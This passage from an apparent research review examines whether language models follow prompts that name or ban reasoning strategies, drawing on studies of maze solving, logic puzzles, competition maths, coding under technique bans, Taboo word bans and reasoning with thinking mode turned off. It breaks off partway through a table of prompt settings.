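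They offer two findings in support. GPT-5's average rose from 2.04 at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.35 at the highest, so more verbal work helped. When o3 had to draw each step, its score fell to 2.77. They also point to people with aphantasia, who report no mental images yet do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks. Of the hundred participants, the one with the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about mental imagery came fifth.

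None of this rules out picture-like processing in the models. Extra reasoning could help a model that uses words to direct an internal picture, and o3's drop may only mean that its image generator draws badly. McCarty and Morales also raise the possibility that keeping track of where things are (spatial imagery) is a separate ability from picturing what they look like (object imagery), in which case a model could have the first without the second.

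Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) build on a similar idea in *The Missing Root*. They argue that spatial understanding needs no pictures, only a record of objects and how they move. They added such a record to a small language model, storing each object's position, angle, size and shape as numbers. Before the model answers a question about the scene, the system blocks its access to all earlier text, so it has to answer from the record. This works as a ban on verbal reasoning that the model can't break, because the block is built into the system rather than written in the prompt. So far they have tested it only on simple two-dimensional scenes.

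The propositional reading also fits the models' good results on the imagery task and poor results on Zeller and colleagues' puzzles. The imagery task uses letters and simple shapes, which have names and familiar forms, while the puzzles use silhouettes and slanted cars, which are hard to describe. But the imagery task included no pictures, so the models may have done worse on the puzzles because they misread the pictures. If the propositional reading is right, telling a model to picture a maze may only make it reason more in words.

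### Counting cells

Some of the models' trouble with pictures comes from miscounting cells. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness on Sokoban boards as well as mazes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the correct row and column of a marked cell 83.3% of the time from text but only 23.3% from a picture, and coordinate labels again closed most of the gap. Almost half of its wrong answers were off by a single cell, as one would expect from miscounting. The labels also raised the share of picture mazes it solved from 13.8% to 38.7% without any training.

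Stronger models also have a milder form of this weakness. GPT-6.1 normally located cells in mazes almost perfectly, but it was right only 43.3% of the time when the maze had flat colours and no grid lines. Adding labels raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

Counting rows and columns is mainly a skill for copying a picture into a grid, since a person following a corridor by eye doesn't need it until they write down the moves. So these findings explain why the default strategy fails on pictures, but they provide little evidence about whether a model has another one. The same is true of the large gain when Zhang and colleagues retrained only the part of the model that processes images. They left the part that reasons unchanged, so the model was probably using its old method on a more accurate copy of the picture.

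### What training can add

In *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the part of the model that reasons and left the image-processing part unchanged. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved fewer than 10% of 4 × 4 mazes. They trained four copies, each on 8,000 worked examples in a different format. The first copy learned to reason in words about directions, the second to give the image coordinates of each step, the third to draw the route on the picture as it went, and the fourth to write only the cells of the finished route. All four then practised on up to 20,000 more mazes, with a reward for correct routes.

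Every copy eventually solved all the training mazes. The copy that drew needed about half as many practice steps as the one that used words, but it ended up no better. The copy that wrote only the route learned faster still and did best on mazes larger than any it had trained on. With the same format, training raised the model's score from 20% to 90.3% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small grid without falling into holes, and from 0% to 75.6% on nine-piece jigsaws.

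This is the best evidence that a model can solve a pictured maze without writing out a search, but the model could do so only after training. It needed worked examples, since a copy that went straight to practice failed to learn. No prompt supplies anything comparable. The result doesn't show that the trained model sees the route as a person does, because it may run through alternatives internally before it writes each cell. Du and colleagues suggest that it learned local rules, such as following corridors, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. The model could easily obey a ban on written search, but its answer is a list of cells, which might break a ban on describing the maze in rows and columns.

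## Do models follow a prompt that names the strategy to use?

The maze prompt named a visual strategy to use instead of search, but models may not have one, so the maze results don't show how models respond in general to prompts that name a strategy. A fairer test uses models whose reasoning anyone can read, and problems they can solve in words by several methods. Researchers have run such tests mainly on logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

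### Four ways to solve a logic puzzle

Without instructions, models tend to favour particular strategies. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave five open models 12 problems that psychologists had given to people. In each problem, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a few rules about which coloured marbles are in a box. Two annotators labelled the strategies in 300 responses by hand and agreed almost perfectly (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.98 out of 1). Zephyr-7B used a strategy called supposition following in 60% of its responses, while LLaMA-2-70B used one called chain construction in 50%. Right answers did not guarantee sound reasoning, since LLaMA-2-7B got 46.7% of the answers right, about as many as by guessing, without producing a single sound argument.

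Mondorf and Plank did not try to change these preferences. A team in Paris did, in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles come from TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 introduced in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024). In one of them:

- A says that if C is a knight, then B is a knave.
- B says that A is a knight if and only if C is a knave.
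- C says that A is a knight.

In supposition following, the solver makes an assumption and traces its consequences. If A is a knave, then A's statement is false, which is possible only if C and B are both knights. But C says that A is a knight, which would be false, and a knight can't say something false. So A is a knight. C has therefore told the truth and is also a knight, and A's statement then makes B a knave. This is a form of serial search, because a solver who reaches a contradiction goes back and tries the opposite assumption.

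Chain construction links one deduction to the next without guessing. C says that A is a knight, so A and C are either both knights or both knaves. B says they are of different kinds, so B is a knave. That makes A's statement true whatever C is, so A is a knight, and therefore C is too.

The Paris team also tested compound and concatenation strategies. The compound strategy combines two statements into an intermediate conclusion, then combines that conclusion with another statement. The concatenation strategy joins statements into a single conclusion that covers them all. Both can be hard to distinguish from chain construction. For example, the chain above could also pass as the compound strategy, because it uses C's and B's statements to show that B is a knave, then combines that result with A's statement.

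### How the instruction changed the method

The team tried three wordings of the prompt. One gave only a definition of the strategy, another added a template with blanks for the model to fill in, and the third gave the definition and a list of general steps. For supposition following, the steps were to number the possible propositions, suppose that one is true or false, trace the consequences, and test the alternative if a contradiction appears. After reading a few outputs of each kind, the team judged that models followed the third wording best and used it from then on. The results therefore cover only that wording, and the team gives no figures for the other two.

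The team then labelled 100 answers to each prompt by hand, along with 100 to a prompt that named no strategy. The models were Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 7 billion. The table shows how often each strategy appeared when the prompt named it and when the prompt named none.

| Strategy | Phi-4, named | Phi-4, none named | R1-Distill, named | R1-Distill, none named |
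|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain construction | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
| Compound | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Concatenation | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

The increase in a strategy's use when the prompt names it is better evidence of steering than the compliance rate. Phi-4 used supposition following in 99% of its answers when told to, the highest rate in the table, but this is the weakest evidence of steering because it used that strategy in 88% of its answers without the instruction. It used concatenation in only 55% of its answers when told to, but that is more than three times its rate without the instruction. Naming the three strategies that the models seldom used by default raised their use by 30 to 69 percentage points. With 100 answers per prompt, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

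The labels are less reliable. Under the team's rules, an answer counts as compound if it derives intermediate conclusions before the final one, so almost any worked solution qualifies. Words such as "suppose" and "assume" counted strongly towards supposition following, and "link" and "concatenate" towards concatenation. Since the prompts used some of the same words, an answer could have received a label partly because it repeated the prompt. The team told its labellers to ignore a brief supposition that the answer didn't develop, but it doesn't report how closely the labellers agreed with each other.

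The table also doesn't show whether the default strategy disappeared. An answer could begin with a full supposition, continue with a chain of deductions, and still be counted as chain construction. The compound prompt even encouraged this mixture by telling the model to trace the implications of "that supposition", although it hadn't asked for one. The phrase seems to be left over from the supposition prompt.

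Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on labels of this kind, because they measured models' internal activity instead of asking someone to classify the text. They gave mathematics problems to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and studied strategies such as setting up equations and working backwards from the answer. A short instruction naming a strategy shifted the internal activity 88% as far as full worked examples did. Placebo instructions of the same length and form, which named no strategy, had almost no effect, so adding an instruction doesn't by itself explain the shift. However, the study kept only the five strategies, out of seven candidates, that prompts could reliably bring about.

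All these models are small by current standards. Larger models might follow such instructions more reliably, or they might be harder to shift from their default strategy.

### Accuracy hardly moved

The Paris team also measured how many puzzles the models solved with each prompt. Besides TruthQuest, it used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and details such as which pet they own. R1-Distill solved only about 15% of these, so the team replaced it with another small model, Qwen3-8B. The last row gives the share of puzzles each model solved with at least one of the four strategy prompts.

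| Prompt | Phi-4, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | R1-Distill, TruthQuest | Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy named | 47.2% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 32.0% |
| Supposition following | 45.1% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Chain construction | 49.0% | 25.1% | 62.5% | 32.0% |
| Compound | 47.1% | 27.0% | 61.4% | 31.0% |
| Concatenation | 47.4% | 25.2% | 63.0% | 31.9% |
| Solved with at least one strategy prompt | 82.9% | 37.7% | 90.1% | 36.4% |

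No strategy prompt moved accuracy by more than 2.2 points from the result with no strategy named. Many answers didn't follow the instruction, so these scores measure the effect of the prompt, not of the strategy. In one case, Phi-4 on ZebraLogic, the average also combines opposite effects. Every strategy prompt raised accuracy on the easier puzzles, by 4 to 7 points, and lowered it on the harder ones, by 2 to 6. The team suspects that its limit on output length caused the drop, because the strategy prompts did especially badly on puzzles with many clues.

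A model's method can change a great deal without much effect on its score. Phi-4's use of chain construction rose from 12% to 61%, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. So GPT-5.4 could have followed the visual prompt in the maze experiment even though it solved almost as many mazes with that prompt as with the standard one.

The team finds more promise in the last row of the table, which it calls the oracle result. This row counts a puzzle as solved if at least one strategy prompt led to the right answer. Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the TruthQuest puzzles by this measure, compared with 49.0% for the best single prompt. According to the team, the difference is how much a model could gain by choosing the right strategy for each puzzle.

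Much of the gap could instead come from having four attempts. The models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If Phi-4's four results on each puzzle had been independent, it would have solved about 92% of the puzzles at least once. They weren't independent, because some puzzles are harder than others, but chance alone could still produce a large gap. TruthQuest is also easy to guess. With three characters there are only eight possible answers, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time and at least one of four guesses is right 41% of the time. The gap is much smaller on ZebraLogic, where lucky guesses are rarer. To separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of extra attempts, we would need to know how many puzzles the prompt with no strategy solved at least once in four runs. The team ran that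 prompt four times per question, but its accuracy tables don't include this number.

Cui and colleagues did compare equal numbers of attempts. They took problems that a model had failed on every initial attempt and gave it extra attempts with its usual prompt, its favoured strategy, or the best alternative strategy. The model solved substantially more of these problems with the alternative strategy. In one example, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the model must find the probability that the sum is even. The model applied a formula by default and concluded that both people had to choose 2, overlooking that two odd primes also have an even sum. It solved the problem when it broke the work into steps.

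This is better evidence that a model may have a useful strategy it doesn't choose. It still overstates what a prompt can achieve, because the researchers picked the best alternative for each problem after seeing which strategies succeeded, and a user writing a prompt can't do that. Picking this way would produce some of the advantage even if all the strategies were equally good.

### Good strategies can make poor instructions

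One might expect to find the right strategy by looking at correct solutions and telling the model to do the same. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, show why this is unreliable. They distinguish a strategy's usage, meaning how often it appears in successful solutions, from its executability, meaning whether it helps a particular model when a prompt supplies it as guidance. They write executability as

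U(s | x; m, π) = P(success | x, s, m, π)

where x is the problem, s is the strategy, m is the model, and π is the fixed prompt format and settings. In words, it is the probability that the model solves the problem when given the strategy. To estimate it, they normally run the model three times, add one to the number of successes, and divide by the number of runs plus two. Two successes in three runs give 3/5, or 0.6. The adjustment prevents three lucky runs from counting as certain success.

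Executability differs from compliance because a hint counts as executable even if it helps by leading the model to some other method. The formula also gives the success rate with the hint, not the improvement over working without it, so almost any strategy will score high on an easy problem. This doesn't matter when comparing strategies for the same problem.

Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 competition-level problems, each with one solution written by a person and one by a model. They used a language model to extract the strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted these into 30 types. Human and model solutions used similar strategies in algebra and number theory and differed most in geometry. There, people tended to add lines to a figure, use symmetry, or work out angles, while models tended to convert the figure into coordinates and solve equations.

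A simple problem from the collection shows the contrast. The task is to find the perimeter of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. One solver can notice that the square's diagonal is the circle's diameter, so the diagonal is 2 and each side is √2. Another might put the corners at (±a, ±a) and use the circle's equation to get 2a² = 1, which also gives sides of √2. Either way, the perimeter is 4√2.

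The researchers then gave individual strategies as hints to Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill. Strategies common in successful solutions did not necessarily help as hints. Hints about coordinates or splitting a problem into cases often worked better when they came from model solutions, while hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from human solutions. Models seldom used those last two strategies themselves, so a model's default is an imperfect guide to which instructions will help it.

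This mismatch is smaller in stronger models but doesn't disappear. Liang and colleagues put usage and executability on a common scale and found an average difference of 0.238 for R1-Distill and 0.173 for GPT-5.1.

### When a named strategy does help

Telling a model which strategy to use can change its method, but it doesn't reliably make the model more accurate. Most of the studies that report gains used strategies chosen to suit the problem, and even then the gains are often small or hard to interpret.

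In the tests by Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 67.3% of the problems from AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, without hints. It solved 70.7% with strategies from human solutions as hints and 69.3% with strategies from model solutions. The larger gain equals one more problem per run. The score rose to 74.0% when the researchers trained a separate system to predict which hints would work. On a broader set of problems, hints from model solutions could lower another model's accuracy in some subjects.

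Liang and colleagues also checked whether models used the hinted strategies, and found that correct solutions were more likely to use them than incorrect ones. But they didn't check how often the same strategies appeared without hints. A model may comply with an instruction by doing what it would have done anyway, as Phi-4's use of supposition following shows.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025, *The CoT Encyclopedia*) report gains of 2.5 to 8.3 points from predicting the best strategy for a question and telling the model to use it. They tested this on questions the model had first answered wrongly, and counted its earlier right answers in the overall score. Retrying only the wrong answers can raise that score but can't lower it, so part of the gain may come from trying again, unless the model also had a second attempt without the instruction.

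The largest gains come from Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They identified the sequences of reasoning steps typical of successful answers and told models to follow them. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the competing positions, list possible resolutions, and trace the consequences of each. These prompts raised the strongest models' scores by 9.7 points across loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but lowered weaker models' scores. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain on dilemmas could mean that the models reasoned better, or that they wrote answers with a structure that GPT-4.1 scored higher.

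Newer models can also lose accuracy when a prompt interferes with their choice of method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave four models 80 mathematics problems and asked for either one solution or several using different strategies. Gemini solved every problem under both prompts. When asked for several solutions, GPT did slightly better, DeepSeek did slightly worse, and Claude's score fell further than DeepSeek's, even though a problem counted as solved if any one of the strategies gave the right answer.

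## Do models find another method when the prompt bans one?

A prompt that only bans a model's default strategy leaves the model to find another. Researchers have tried such prompts on puzzles, programs, stories and word games. A model can obey these bans using words or code, whereas the maze ban called for a visual strategy.

### Brute force on brainteasers

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, took the hardest 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles from Braingle, a website whose users rate puzzles for difficulty. A solver can find the answer to many of them through either a clever observation or brute force, which is much the same as serial search.

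Seven models tried the puzzles under two prompts. With the ordinary prompt, they were told to spell out their reasoning. With the "Math prompt", they were told they would get "no credit" for brute force, guess-and-check or unnecessary code. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each solution used brute force. The table gives the results for the four strongest models.

| Model and puzzles | Brute force, ordinary prompt | Brute force, Math prompt | Correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, Math prompt |
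|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, mathematics | 13.0% | 6.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 20.0% | 17.6% | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 24.1% | 20.0% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, mathematics | 40.8% | 38.4% | 58.0% | 55.6% |
| o3, logic | 17.9% | 12.9% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, logic | 16.5% | 14.8% | 44.6% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, logic | 21.2% | 18.9% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
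| DeepSeek-V3, logic | 38.8% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 40.8% |

The Math prompt halved o3's use of brute force on the mathematics puzzles but changed the other models' use of it much less. Han and colleagues call prompting a strong influence in one place and say in another that simply discouraging brute force had minimal impact. Their figures support the second statement for every model except o3.

One of their examples shows a successful change. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. The first two facts imply that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy. With no ban, o3 derives this ratio and then writes that "a direct check" gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue.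 That check could cover more than a hundred thousand pairs of amounts.

With the ban, the solution goes on with algebra. It writes Sue's amount as d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R, where n is the number of digits, d is the first digit and R is the rest. Sandy then has 10R + d, and the 7/5 ratio gives

R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7) / 65

Taking n = 6 and d = 5 gives R = 38,461, which leads to the same answer. The solution doesn't show how the six-digit length was chosen. Trying each length in turn would still be a search, though a very short one.

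It is hard to say how much of o3's improvement came from the ban, because the Math prompt also demanded a full justification for every step, and that alone might make a model drop "a direct check shows". The judge also read only the written solution, so a model could find the answer by searching in its reasoning trace and then write up a neat argument that earns credit. Han and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 often gave only a final answer, so its low rate of brute force may be partly because the judge had no working to read.

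The researchers also gave the models a hint for each puzzle. On the logic puzzles, a hint without the ban reduced o3's use of brute force from 17.9% to 9.4%, a larger drop than the ban alone produced. Both together reduced it to 6.0%. This suggests that o3 sometimes used brute force because it lacked the idea it needed, which a ban doesn't supply. But on the mathematics puzzles, the ban did more than the hint. The ban's effect also depended on the type of puzzle. On arithmetic puzzles, it reduced o3's rate from 26.3% to 5.3%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 85%.

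### Banning one technique after another

A fixed ban on brute force does nothing to a model that wasn't going to use it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, avoid this with a method they call denial prompting, which bans something the model has just done:

1. The model writes a program that solves a problem.
2. A model lists the techniques in that program, choosing from a fixed list that runs from "for loop" to "dynamic programming".
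3. The researchers' software picks one of these at random and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. The model tries again, and the process repeats with the earlier bans still in force.

They used GPT-4 for both the solving and the listing, and ran up to five rounds on 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They then gave the resulting test set, NeoCoder, to GPT-4 and other models.

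One of its problems gives the solver an even number of integers to pair up as the coordinates of points. The solver must make the shortest path through all the points as short as possible, counting only horizontal and vertical distance. The solution is to sort the numbers and use the smaller half as x-coordinates and the larger half as y-coordinates. For 2, 9, 4 and 12, this gives the points (2, 9) and (4, 12), which are 2 + 3 = 5 apart.

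A program has to do this for several sets of numbers, and the obvious way is a for loop that handles each set. The first round bans for loops, so a programmer could instead write a function that handles one set and then calls itself for the next, with an if statement to stop it when no sets remain. The second round bans if statements. The programmer could then use a while loop, which has a stopping condition built in.

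A program can still sort the numbers and split them in half under these two bans, and under the third, which forbids while loops. Only the fourth round, which bans sorting, affects how the program solves the problem, and even then it could find the two halves another way. Many of the bans in NeoCoder are therefore closer to bans on style than on strategy. This should make them easier to obey, but GPT-4 still struggled as they accumulated. The table rounds its results to whole percentages.

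| Number of bans | Obeyed every ban | Correct | Correct and obeyed every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 75% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 33% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 2% | 0% |

Compliance fell partly because breaking any one ban counts as a failure. If GPT-4 had obeyed each ban 75.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would have obeyed all five 24% of the time. It actually obeyed all five 14.4% of the time, so the bans were somewhat harder to obey together than separately.

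With two bans, about half of GPT-4's correct programs broke at least one of them. With five, every correct program did.

The bans pushed GPT-4 towards different techniques. Lu and colleagues collected 30 correct human solutions to each problem and measured the share of techniques in GPT-4's programs that appeared in none of them. That share rose from 4.5% with no bans to 15.3% with five, but the unusual techniques seldom worked.

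The researchers used the same human solutions to compare GPT-4 with people. With up to two bans, people did clearly better. However, nobody had asked these programmers to avoid anything. The researchers had collected only correct solutions, then checked which ones happened not to use the banned techniques. The comparison therefore can't show how well people cope with a ban, but it does show that GPT-4 often missed permitted solutions that existed. With more than three bans, the human score was also close to zero, so some of those problems may have had no reasonable solution left.

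### Bans with a known way around them

NeoCoder's results come from a version of GPT-4 released in 2023. In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and tried to make sure every problem remained solvable. Their test set includes 551 Python problems with bans. To build it, they had a model examine a working program and ban something the program relied on. A solver model then had a few attempts to write a program that passed the tests and obeyed all the bans so far. Each time it succeeded, they kept the new version of the problem and added another ban, stopping when it failed.

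Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved fewer than 60% of these problems on its first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 23.5%, and automatic searches for a better prompt raised that only to 27.9%. These scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the bans, because the researchers started with hard problems and removed any that GPT-4 solved in all five attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode helped noticeably on the problems with bans, but hardly at all on another set that asked models to combine ideas from different fields. In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models wrote correct programs more often, but their programs were no further from the usual solution. The researchers suggest that larger models learn common patterns more thoroughly and so tend to stay near them.

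They also describe two solutions in detail as evidence that bans can produce real creativity. Neither example is as convincing as they suggest.

In one problem, the program has to work out how many hamburgers a cook can make from the ingredients in the kitchen plus whatever the budget will buy. The usual solution is binary search, which checks a number in the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. When the prompt bans binary search, the model writes a program that calculates a number it uses as an upper limit and steps down from it, in huge steps and then smaller ones, until the budget covers the cost.

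This does look like a different algorithm, but the program as printed is wrong. It calculates its limit as if the cook had to buy every ingredient for each extra hamburger, and so ignores leftovers. Suppose a hamburger needs one bread, one sausage and one cheese, each costing $1, and the cook has three breads, one sausage, one cheese and $4. The cook can make one hamburger without shopping, then spend $2 on each of two more, for a total of three. The program calculates a limit of two, which the budget covers, so it returns two. The budget always covers the limit, so the program never steps down from it. Wang and colleagues present this as a success, so their tests may have missed the error.

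The other problem is to produce a table that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. The bans cover loops, the standard formula "or any direct equivalent", formatted printing and early exits. Qwen2.5-72B replaced the 5/9 in the formula with 1/3 + 2/9, which is the same number, and replaced the loop with a function that prints one row and then calls itself for the next.

It is debatable whether this obeys the bans. The sum is arguably a direct equivalent of the standard formula. The function also calls itself, which is recursion, and the researchers' instructions to the model that judges compliance give "recursion that mimics a loop" as an example of breaking a ban on loops. That judge agreed well with human labels overall, but this case shows that even a ban on a piece of code can have an unclear boundary.

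### Stories, poems and practical problems

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried denial prompting outside programming. They ran three rounds with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model whose training data is public, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. After each round, GPT-4o picked out the main concepts in the answer, and the next prompt banned them. The banned concepts were elements such as themes and character arcs for short stories, and literary devices for lines of poetry. In the third task, MacGyver, the model had to explain how to solve a practical problem with the objects at hand, and the bans covered steps in its reasoning.

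The researchers scored each answer for novelty, which they define as

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality is the share of short word sequences in the answer that don't appear in the model's training data. Quality is GPT-4o's rating of the answer, rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer scores well only if both are high.

Denial prompting lowered quality in all three tasks, from 0.85 to 0.74 for stories, 0.62 to 0.59 for poems and 0.62 to 0.56 for practical problems. Novelty still rose slightly for stories and poems because their wording became more original. For the practical problems, novelty fell because originality dropped along with quality. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the drop in originality to answers that had broken down into poor text.

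A likely reason for the difference is that a writer can replace one theme with almost any other, whereas a practical problem may have only a few workable solutions. If a ban removes a necessary step, the model has no good replacement. But quality on the practical problems fell just as far, to 0.55, when the researchers banned nothing and simply asked for rare and high-quality answers, so pushing this model away from its first answer seems to have been enough to lower quality.

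The study is also weak evidence about strategies because it measures originality by comparing wording. A model could score as more original by describing the same solution in unusual words, and the measure could miss a new solution described in common phrases.

### Forbidden words

Models do much better when the ban covers only words. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess but can't use the forbidden words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards. The prompt banned the forbidden words and any others formed from the same roots.

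Google's Gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in 91.2% of its descriptions when the prompt banned them, and in 34.0% when there was no ban. With the ban, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 97.4% when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it avoided them in 72.2%, compared with 24.7% when there was no ban.

The researchers also tried enforcing the ban with software that stops the model from producing a forbidden word. For Gemma, this raised compliance to between 96% and 99%, depending on the version. It also made the target easier to guess from the descriptions. When Gemma was the guesser, the target was among its ten most likely first guesses for 17.0% of the descriptions written under one version of the block, compared with 11.3% of those written under the prompt alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model that has to avoid forbidden words on its own becomes overcautious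 and writes vaguer descriptions.

### Why a word is easier to avoid than a way of thinking

These studies used different measures, but we can compare them roughly by the share of violations the ban removed. For Gemma playing Taboo, the ban cut violations by 87%, from 66% of descriptions to about 9%. In NeoCoder, the first ban covered a technique GPT-4 had just used, and GPT-4 avoided it about 75% of the time. On the mathematics brainteasers, the Math prompt removed about half of o3's brute-force solutions and at most 17% of any other model's. The models and judges differ, and some puzzles may have no good solution except brute force, so the order of the results matters more than the exact figures.

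One reason for the order is that a model can directly check whether a description contains a forbidden word, and mostly the same is true of a for loop in a program. Brute force is a matter of degree. The algebraic solution to the Sandy and Sue puzzle may still have involved trying several lengths, and the Math prompt doesn't specify how many cases a model may try before its method counts as brute force.

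Bans on words and code apply to the finished product. In the Taboo study, gpt-oss-20b could use the forbidden words in its reasoning as long as they stayed out of the description. It could draft a clue, check it against the list, and change it, which may be why reasoning raised its compliance by 25 points. A model can't comply with a ban on a way of thinking by revising its answer. If the maze prompt forbids written search, a model that searches in its trace has broken the ban even if it leaves the search out of its reply.

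Words and code constructs also tend to have close substitutes. A while loop can replace a for loop, and a speaker who can't say "dog" can say "pet that barks". But a reasoning strategy may have no substitute the model can use, and then the model can obey the ban only by giving up on the problem.

If this is right, word and code bans should also fail when the substitute is poor or missing, and there is some evidence that they do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of coding instructions that matched their habits, but that compliance was about nine percentage points lower for instructions that went against them. "Use X" also seemed easier to follow than "do not use Y", perhaps because it supplies the replacement. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds that models often say a single banned word anyway, and that naming the word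 sometimes makes it more likely to appear. One example is asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris", which leaves the model no correct substitute.

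## Can a model be told to answer without reasoning step by step?

A prompt can ban all written reasoning instead of just one method. This would be useful to a tester, because a model that writes only its answer can't search a maze in writing. But the model may still write out its reasoning, and if it doesn't, it may lose other useful steps along with the search. That may be why GPT-5.4 did so badly on mazes without reasoning.

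### Why an empty reasoning trace proves little

Many reasoning models have a switch that turns off their thinking mode. The model then leaves its reasoning trace empty and goes straight to its reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that models often still reason in the reply itself. They turned off thinking in three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and gave them mathematics and science questions. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies.

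On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, turning thinking mode off cut Qwen3-8B's average output from 11,395 tokens to 4,062 and its accuracy from 63% to 24%. An older Qwen model of similar size with no thinking mode averaged 1,729 tokens. Turning thinking mode off therefore reduced Qwen3-8B's reasoning but did not end it. In one reply with thinking mode off, the model went through numbered steps, said that something was not correct, and continued to a wrong answer.

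The model may do some of this reasoning because the prompt asks for it. The only prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to "reason step by step", even with thinking off. Turning thinking off also doesn't tell the model to leave out its working, which people who ask mathematics questions often want to see.

A short reply is no better as evidence that a model answered without reasoning step by step, because it can still contain a step. For example, if the question is 42 + 79, the reply "42 + 80 − 1 = 121" rounds 79 up to 80 and then subtracts 1.

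### Measuring the text before the answer

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, therefore examine the reply itself. They divide it into the final answer, A, and the readable text before it, T, which includes any trace the provider shows. They then apply three measures.

The Empty-Thinking Rate is the percentage of replies that contain nothing but an answer in the required format.

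Question-Pre-answer Relevance measures how closely T relates to the question, Q. An embedding model, φ, turns each text into a vector in such a way that related texts point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

relevance = cos(φ(Q), φ(T)), or 0 if T is empty

The Explicit Inference Rate is the percentage of all replies in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, finds an inference step that addresses the question, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. The judge receives only Q and T. Restating the question or giving a relevant fact doesn't count.

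Lei and colleagues illustrate the measures with six replies to "42+79=?", all of which end in 121. This table uses made-up replies of the same kinds.

| Text before "121" | Empty? | Relevance | Explicit inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Yes | 0 | No |
| 42 + 80 − 1 = | No | High | Yes |
| Add the units: 2 + 9 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1. Then 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. | No | High | Yes |
| The answer is | No | Low | No |
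| Happy to help. I'll take a moment to consider this carefully before I reply. | No | Low | No |
| Addition combines two numbers into a total. | No | Fairly high | No |

The last reply shows why relevance alone isn't enough to identify reasoning. A definition of addition is relevant to the question, but it doesn't help anyone reach 121. Lei and colleagues base their main conclusions on the other two measures.

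They also had five people label a sample of 600 replies, and these labels matched the judge's 98.8% of the time. Of those replies, 198 had no text to label, so agreement was automatic. Without those, the figure is still about 98%.

### Six settings and three kinds of answer

The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash under these settings:

| Setting | Thinking mode | Addition to the prompt or reply |
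|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | None |
| Thinking off | Off | None |
| Step by step | Off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft | Off | The model may write a very short lead-in but must not explain |
| Strict | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled | Off | The model's reply already begins "The answer is", and the model continues from there |

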